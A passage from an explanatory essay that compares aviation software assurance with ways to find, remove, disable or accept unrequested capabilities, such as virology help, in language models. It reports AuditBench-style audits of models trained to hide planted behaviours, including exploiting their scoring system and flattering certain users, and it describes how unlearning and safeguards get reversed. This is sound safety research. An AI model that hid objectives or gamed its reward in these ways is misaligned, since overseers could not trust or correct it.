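Both calculations assume that the trials are independent draws from the same source as real use. A search for unknown capabilities usually violates this assumption.

Test tasks differ from what users do. Böhme notes that estimates from fuzzing hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate from its starting files. Similarly, a clean result from tasks that GPT-4o invented applies only to tasks that GPT-4o would invent. If no scientist ever proposes a task with a scanned letter, running more rounds won't test how the model handles scanned letters.

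The trials also influence one another. A good fuzzer keeps inputs that reached new code and alters them further, so one lucky input can lead to many others that reach new code. In Böhme's example, the fuzzer had run 70.5 percent of the library's statements after 10 minutes. The forecast for 15 minutes was 71.7 percent, but the actual figure was 83.3 percent. The chance of discovering a given error rises during such a search, which Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. They developed new estimators to deal with it, though the ordinary ones still worked reasonably well in Böhme's earlier tests on six programs despite this bias.

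The search by Lu and colleagues is adaptive, because the scientist sees earlier tasks and tries to propose something different. The 20 percent of proposals that were still new therefore does not estimate the chance that an ordinary user's request involves a new capability. The filter also discards the repeats that the Good-Turing estimate needs. Testers who want that estimate could run a separate, unfiltered set of tasks drawn at random from realistic requests, and use the adaptive search only to find as many capabilities as possible.

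Users also adapt, which neither calculation allows for. After somebody solves one old cipher with a model, others try more of them, and use of that capability can jump within weeks. An attacker who finds a prompt that almost works will keep improving it.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from its probability

The $3/n$ bound counts all failures equally, but some are much closer to success than others. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measure this closeness by a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to the query shows a particular behaviour. This probability may be one in a million, in which case a single answer will almost certainly not show the behaviour.

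They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries grows predictably with the size of the set. If $Q(n)$ is the level that only one query in $n$ reaches, then for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx c\,n^{-k},$$

where $c$ and $k$ are constants that they estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the test set. This means that $-\ln Q$ shrinks by the same factor whenever $n$ grows tenfold. In an invented example where the factor is two-thirds:

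| Number of queries | Highest probability to expect | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Even if the testers have never seen the behaviour in an ordinary answer, they can predict that at least one of 100,000 queries will produce it fairly often.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using Claude models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Overestimates are safer than underestimates, and across their experiments on the highest probability, the method underestimated it 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

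A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the forecast is still more useful than having no estimate for the next 89,100 queries. The method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same source. It also requires a precise definition of the behaviour, such as a key ingredient appearing in the answer. It can therefore estimate how often a known danger will occur, but cannot find one that nobody has described. Jones and colleagues add that relying on only ten values makes the forecast sensitive to which queries are in the test set.

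### Blind audits with planted behaviours

Researchers have begun to test search methods in the most direct way, by hiding something in a language model and seeing whether the methods find it.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report this result in *AuditBench* and point out that such exercises need many people and cannot be repeated once the participants know the answer. They replaced the people with an AI investigator and built 56 models for it to audit.

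Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, others invent citations about AI safety, and others give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that show it or on documents that describe it. They then gave each model one of two kinds of further training to stop it from confessing, so there are $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models.

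The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was correct. It repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
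| None | 35.5% |
| Many answers whose first words the investigator's side supplied | 51.6% |
| Many messages that the model wrote in the role of the user | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of plain text, without the chat format | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts. When the investigator had to write its own, the same techniques gave no improvement over ordinary chat, and in two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the investigator never used it. This is like the gap between a model's ordinary and best performance, except that here the investigator's own ability needed drawing out.

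Having the model write the user's messages was especially effective at exposing the model that flattered Anthropic researchers. Ordinary chat rarely exposed it because the investigator had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. In the messages the model wrote, many users said they were from Anthropic, and the investigator then tested how the model treated such users. The investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions trained less strongly against confessing.

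Petri's transcripts show how a list of known concerns can narrow a search. Petri used a standard set of scenarios, mostly about opportunities for sabotage. Investigators who read its summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those who didn't, and many of their questions followed ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. They found one planted behaviour, excessive concern for animal welfare, in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 without the summaries. They did better with models that gave in to users who were wrong, finding this behaviour in 41 runs, compared with 17 without the summaries.

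Features from sparse autoencoders helped little overall, although they could in principle point to something an evaluation never covered. In one kind of model, detection of a bias against AI regulation rose from 1 of 16 runs to 8 with these features, but to 14 or 15 with several other tools. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the features pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator still asked only general questions about puzzles and code.

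Detection rates like these make it possible to say how much a clean search is worth. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. If a search finds such behaviours with probability $s$ and never raises a false alarm, then after a clean result the chance is

$$\frac{0.5\,(1-s)}{0.5\,(1-s) + 0.5} = \frac{1-s}{2-s}.$$

For the best tool, with $s = 0.58$, the reviewer's estimate falls from 50 to about 30 percent. The hardest models were trained on conversations and then trained not to confess, using the stronger method. The average success rate across tools for these models was 22.2 percent, which lowers the estimate only to 44 percent.

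Real audits could go better or worse than this. Newer models would probably make better investigators than Haiku 4.5. But the benchmark gave the investigator ten guesses and the premise that there was something to find, so it does not measure false alarms. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow training leaves clear traces inside a model, which may make planted behaviours easier to detect than ones that emerge gradually during ordinary training.

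The planted behaviours are also mostly tendencies, which a model may show without anyone asking, but an unintended capability can stay hidden until someone sets the right task. Researchers could test whether a search finds such capabilities by training a model in one obscure skill, such as breaking a particular cipher, and counting how often a task-inventing scientist discovers it. Lu and colleagues checked their tasks and scores against human judgment, but they did not measure how many of a model's abilities their search missed.

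## Removing, disabling or accepting an unrequested capability

Suppose testers discover that a new language model gives detailed virology help that its developer never asked for. It explains how particular viruses infect cells, interprets laboratory results and suggests what to change when an experiment fails. This knowledge could help someone make a vaccine or a weapon, so the developer has to decide whether to remove the capability, disable it or accept it.

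An aircraft team can adopt, remove or deactivate unrequested code, or keep it after showing that it is harmless. Each option has a counterpart for an AI model.

| Option | Spoiler branch | Virology help | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | Write a derived requirement that demands weight on the wheels | Specify which virology tasks the model should do, and test them | The answers are right, and safety reviewers accept the tasks |
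| Remove | Delete the branch | Filter the training data, unlearn the knowledge or delete the weights that hold it | The ability stays away and other abilities survive |
| Disable | Make it depend on a special plug | Train the model to refuse, screen requests and answers, or restrict access | Only the intended users can get the help |
| Accept | Show that it cannot affect safety | Judge that the help adds too little danger to matter | The limits of what the model can do, even with serious effort to draw it out |

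### Adopting part of the capability

Whatever the model already does would satisfy a requirement to "help with virology", just as the maintenance branch satisfied the requirement copied from it. A better requirement would name particular tasks, such as explaining immune responses to students, and exclude others, such as making a virus more dangerous. Virologists could then write test questions and expected answers before seeing the model's output.

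O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) warn in *Deep Ignorance* that definitions of harmful knowledge usually leave grey areas, because the same information can be harmless or harmful depending on its use. When they checked whether a model had kept its harmless biology knowledge, they had to leave out the virology questions of a standard exam, because these overlapped too much with their test of hazardous knowledge. A developer will therefore probably adopt some of the virology help and need another option for the rest.

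### Filtering the training data

A model has little chance to learn virology if its training text contains almost none. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for technical terms taken from papers close to hazardous biology. About 92 percent of the documents had too few of these terms to need a closer look and went straight into the main training data.
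2. A small classifier read the others and rejected those it considered likely to contain hazardous knowledge.

The experiments also included a cruder filter that rejected every document the keyword search had flagged. Even the full two-stage filter increased training computation by only 0.83 percent.

The researchers tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, they did not show the model the options together, and instead checked which answer it rated most likely.

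| Test | No filter | Keywords only | Keywords, plus the classifier in the last part of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threats, options shown together | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biological threats, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU, a broad exam) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing scores 25 percent on these multiple-choice tests, so the filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. They did somewhat better when they could compare the options.

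O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text to see whether the knowledge would return. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

That is still cheap in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing needed to reverse this filter would cost less than $100, given suitable data. In their own experiments, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict missing parts of protein sequences. Restoring the lost performance cost at most about $80, even for the largest model, which has 3 billion weights. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be the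 greater obstacle, since creating the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000.

Filtering training data more finely can remove more of an unwanted capability. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. To find medical tokens, they labelled sample texts with about 600 features from a sparse autoencoder, then trained a classifier that needed less computation on those labels. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

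The newest method adds active suppression to filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine as the stand-in. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, but kept some of it for a different purpose. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on these medical documents with the sign of the usual rule reversed,

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

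so that the model became worse at predicting them. For a model with about 1 billion weights, restoring its performance on medical papers to the unfiltered level took 2.09 million tokens of further training, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. This is 20 times as much, but it is only about 0.01 percent of the roughly 20 billion tokens in the original training.

All these filters have to be applied before training, so they can keep the virology knowledge out of a successor but cannot remove it from the model in which testers found it. Filters also need a recognisable body of text to remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Virology has its own journals and vocabulary, but if a model learned to exploit software flaws from ordinary coding tasks, there may be no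 separate set of documents to leave out.

### Unlearning after training

The developer can try to change the existing model through unlearning, which is further training meant to erase a capability. A widely used method called RMU pushes the model's internal activity on text about the unwanted subject towards a random direction, while keeping its activity on other text the same. This takes much less compute than training a new model, but the capability tends to return quickly.

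*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. After RMU, the model regained its original performance on biology in 50 steps of further training, while a model that had never seen the biology articles needed 325 steps to reach the same level. In Rathi and Radford's largest model, undoing token filtering took 13 times as much training text as undoing RMU. Glarou and Jaggi found a ratio of only about 1.5, so the advantage of token filtering depends a good deal on the set-up.

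The return of this knowledge suggests that unlearning hides a capability more than it erases it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this directly in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English one until their outputs were almost identical, even on Korean text. When they then trained both models on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model.

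Testing an AI model may not show whether a capability has been removed, because two models can give nearly the same answers to every test question even when one has kept most of what it needs to regain the capability. In an ordinary program, engineers can confirm that a branch has been deleted by reading the code.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that harmless examples can restore content that a model has unlearned, even when the examples do not contain it. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), training on unrelated material moved the weights back along the path they had taken during erasure. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on Wikipedia text, the filtered models still did not know the removed biology, but circuit breaking, a leading safeguard added after training, quickly stopped working. A developer who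 relies on unlearning would therefore have to check for virology knowledge again after every update, even one unrelated to biology.

### Copying the model without the capability

Lee and colleagues also found a remedy, which is to train a new model with random weights to imitate the unlearned one. This process, called distillation, transfers the visible behaviour but not the capability that unlearning left hidden. In some of their experiments, the copy relearned the removed subject about as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

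Training a copy from scratch is expensive, so they developed a version that only partly damages the old model before repairing it. If $\theta$ stands for the weights after unlearning and $N$ for random numbers, the damaged model has the weights

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N.$$

The developer chooses $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the size of the random numbers. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 changes nothing, and setting both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1 amounts to starting from scratch. The damaged model then learns to imitate the undamaged one. A larger $\alpha$ removes the capability more thoroughly but makes the repair take longer.

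At its strongest setting, the method made models as resistant to relearning as perfect filtering did, using 60 to 80 percent of the computation of a full retraining. It needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data, whereas filtering requires classifying all of it. This is the most suitable removal method for a capability discovered late, although even 60 percent of the cost of training a leading model is very expensive. Developers who already distil large models into cheaper ones could add the unlearning step at little extra cost.

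### Confining knowledge to removable weights

A branch is easy to delete because it is a separate piece of code. Several groups have tried to make parts of a model's knowledge similarly separate by controlling which weights each text may change during training. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), researchers directed the training updates from 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small set of neurons in a model with 0.7 billion weights. After they deleted those neurons and retrained the model on some virology text, its loss had risen by 0.182 on hazardous biology and by 0.032 on ordinary web text.

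Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. With these deleted, the model took 350 steps to relearn the subject, about as many as after filtering. The method also tolerates mislabelled text better than filtering does. In a separate experiment that removed Spanish from a small bilingual model, 144 million Spanish tokens were missed in labelling. The remaining weights learned only as much from them as an ordinary model would have learned from about 1 million. Once the reserved weights specialise in a subject, they apparently store most of what the model learns about it, even from unlabelled text.

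Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer:

1. On virology text, the main network and the virology module run together. Training always updates the module, but updates the main network only half the time.
2. On ordinary text, the main network usually runs alone. One time in five, a randomly chosen module runs with it, so the network learns to work either way.
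3. After training, the developer switches off whichever modules a given user should not have.

The four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, allow $2^4 = 16$ combinations. One training run gave results close to those of five models trained on separately filtered data, using a fifth of the compute. The similarity held for models of up to 5 billion weights.

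When the researchers labelled only half of the training data, the model without the modules was as capable in the excluded subjects as an ordinary model after 60 percent of its training. With filtering, the figure was 85 percent. Removing the modules therefore still left considerable capability. The developer must also choose the subjects before training, so a capability that nobody foresaw will have no module. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, describes the results as preliminary. None of its production models use GRAM, and it is not sure that any ever will.

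### Refusals, classifiers and restricted access

The developer can keep the virology knowledge and try to stop people from using it. In refusal training, the model learns from examples in which it declines certain requests. An input classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that reads each request before the main model answers, and an output classifier reads the answer and can block it. With restricted access, the developer offers the capability only to people with a legitimate need, such as vaccine researchers whose employer it has checked.

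Under DO-178C, a team that deactivates code must show that it cannot run inadvertently. For the spoiler branch with its special plug, engineers can list every combination of plug and maintenance code and confirm that only one of them raises the spoilers. They cannot make such a list for a virology classifier, which must classify requests by meaning when people can word them in endless ways. The classifier is itself a neural network trained on examples, without complete requirements. Testers can estimate how often it fails, but they cannot show that it never will.

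"Inadvertently" also describes a much easier problem. DO-178C is concerned with accidents, and aviation handles deliberate attacks under separate security standards. Nobody in normal service keeps trying to make deactivated spoiler code run, but some people do keep trying to misuse a model. If safeguards stopped 99.9 percent of dangerous requests and each attempt were independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeded would be

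$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

In practice, people learn from failed attempts, which raises the risk, but the developer can notice repeated attempts and close the account, which lowers it. O'Brien and colleagues expect classifiers to make attacks succeed much less often, but not to prevent them all. Rathi and Radford are more pessimistic and describe the contest between safeguards and attackers as a perpetual game of cat and mouse.

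A safeguard can also block legitimate use. The plug on the spoiler branch never prevents a normal landing, but a strict classifier may block a medical student's legitimate request. Making the classifier less strict increases the number of dangerous requests that get through.

Restricted access fits the aviation rule better, particularly if the public version of the model lacks the capability altogether. With GRAM, a public model could run without its virology module, and no request, however worded, would switch it on. O'Brien and colleagues suggest another arrangement. Their filtered models could still answer biology questions when given the relevant text, so a company could train a model without hazardous knowledge and connect it to a specialised database for trusted users only. In both designs, engineers can check a definite setting, as they would check the plug, but the company still has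 to decide correctly whom to trust. It would also have to test the version with virology as thoroughly as DO-178C requires for an approved configuration.

Removing knowledge from a model can interfere with training it to refuse questions. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions while answering others. After token filtering with removal, the model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same refusal training, and hardly ever refused harmless ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Filtered models also had trouble telling infectious disease from neurology. A developer who wanted a model to refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other might do better not to filter out the knowledge.

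### Thresholds for an acceptable capability

Most of a model's virology help may be no more dangerous than a textbook. The leading developers decide when that stops being true by setting capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, each describing a level of ability at which a particular harm becomes a serious concern. A developer accepts a capability as it is unless it exceeds the threshold, in which case the developer accepts it only with stronger safeguards or holds the model back.

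O'Brien and colleagues collected three such decisions from 2025. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind warned that a version of Gemini might reach the company's threshold within a few months.

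As worded, the Opus 4 decision places the burden of proof on showing safety, as aviation does. Anthropic acted because it lacked evidence that the model was safe enough, without waiting for evidence that it was dangerous. A threshold is also more like a software level than a finding that a capability is harmless. When a model crosses it, the developer must do more, but the capability can still be acceptable.

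To accept the virology help without extra safeguards, the developer would need several kinds of evidence:

- Scores on factual questions are a start, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that WMDP-Bio tests only knowledge. Real harm may also require reading images and using tools.
- Testers have to make a serious effort to draw out the ability, with the tools and documents a user could supply. The filtered models that scored at chance from memory did well on questions that came with the relevant text.
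- If the model turns out to be capable, the developer has to estimate how much it adds to what people can already do with books and search engines. The most direct method is to give similar groups of people harmless laboratory problems, with and without the model.
- If the developer claims that the model lacks the ability, further training is a stronger test than questions alone. Several researchers whom O'Brien and colleagues cite argue that a capability is probably absent if many kinds of tampering fail to bring it out.

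The judgement is still less exact than the one made in aviation, because the effect of the help depends on who receives it, what equipment they have and what they would have achieved without it.

### After the weights are public

Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can run and change the models on their own computers. This removes most of the ways to disable a capability. The developer can no longer restrict access, watch for misuse, make anyone run its classifiers, or stop people from training the refusals away. If testers discover a month after release that the model helps with virology, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the copies people already have. An airline, by contrast, must install a mandatory correction to keep flying the aircraft.

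A developer can still remove a capability before publishing the model. Filtering and suppression during training are the most durable methods, and a developer could also delete a GRAM module from the published files. Ordinary unlearning is a poor choice because a small amount of further training reverses it.

Accepting the capability is also possible, but the judgement has to cover every model someone could make from the published one. Testers would have to examine versions with further training in virology and allow for tools that do not exist yet. By contrast, a company that serves the model from its own computers can revise a mistaken judgement the same day.

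### What removal does to the rest of the model

After the spoiler team deletes the maintenance branch, the landing logic works as before. But a model uses many of the same weights for virology, immunology and general biology, so removing its knowledge of one can damage its knowledge of the others. Glarou and Jaggi measured this damage for medicine and the related field of biology in their largest models. The table gives the rise in loss compared with an unfiltered model, so a higher number means worse performance.

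| Method | Medical questions | Biology questions | Other exam questions | General web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | +0.06 |
| Unlearning with RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | +0.06 |
| Filtering with suppression during training | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | +0.01 |

Every method made the model worse at biology, which the researchers wanted to keep. The rise in loss for biology was about a third as large as for medicine with either kind of filtering, a quarter with RMU and a seventh with suppression. These ratios are rough because the questions differ between the subjects. Performance fell much less on subjects further from medicine, and document filtering slightly improved performance on general text, probably because the model spent more of its training on it.

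The damage from removing a capability depends on how much its subject overlaps with the subjects being kept. In the protein models of Maiwald and colleagues, filtering out viral proteins changed the loss on non-viral proteins by at most 0.008. In the models with 650 million weights, it changed the loss on viral proteins by 0.36 to 0.44. A language model's knowledge of virology is probably closer to the medical case, because the same articles discuss viruses, vaccines and the immune system.

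Other methods also reduce a model's general performance. After Shilov and colleagues deleted the reserved weights from their Wikipedia model, it was about as good at general subjects as an ordinary model with 5 percent less training. When Lee and colleagues applied their distillation method to Google's existing Gemma 2 2B model, its MMLU score fell by 4.88 percent on average. They attribute the drop to the short repair, which used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original training.

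At worst, unlearning can severely damage a model's general abilities. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a version of Zephyr 7B whose general accuracy fell to 26 percent after unlearning, close to guessing on four-option questions. Further training on the removed subject raised it to 55 percent, so the model had not lost that subject in particular. A developer who looked only at the low score on hazardous questions would have counted the removal as a success.

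Standard exams catch a collapse like that, but they can miss smaller losses. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters discard a lot of text and may change the model in ways that ordinary benchmarks do not measure. After deleting a branch, aircraft engineers can retest the parts of the program that the change affects. Removing knowledge of virology from a model, however, could affect almost anything it does, and the developer has no complete list of capabilities to retest.
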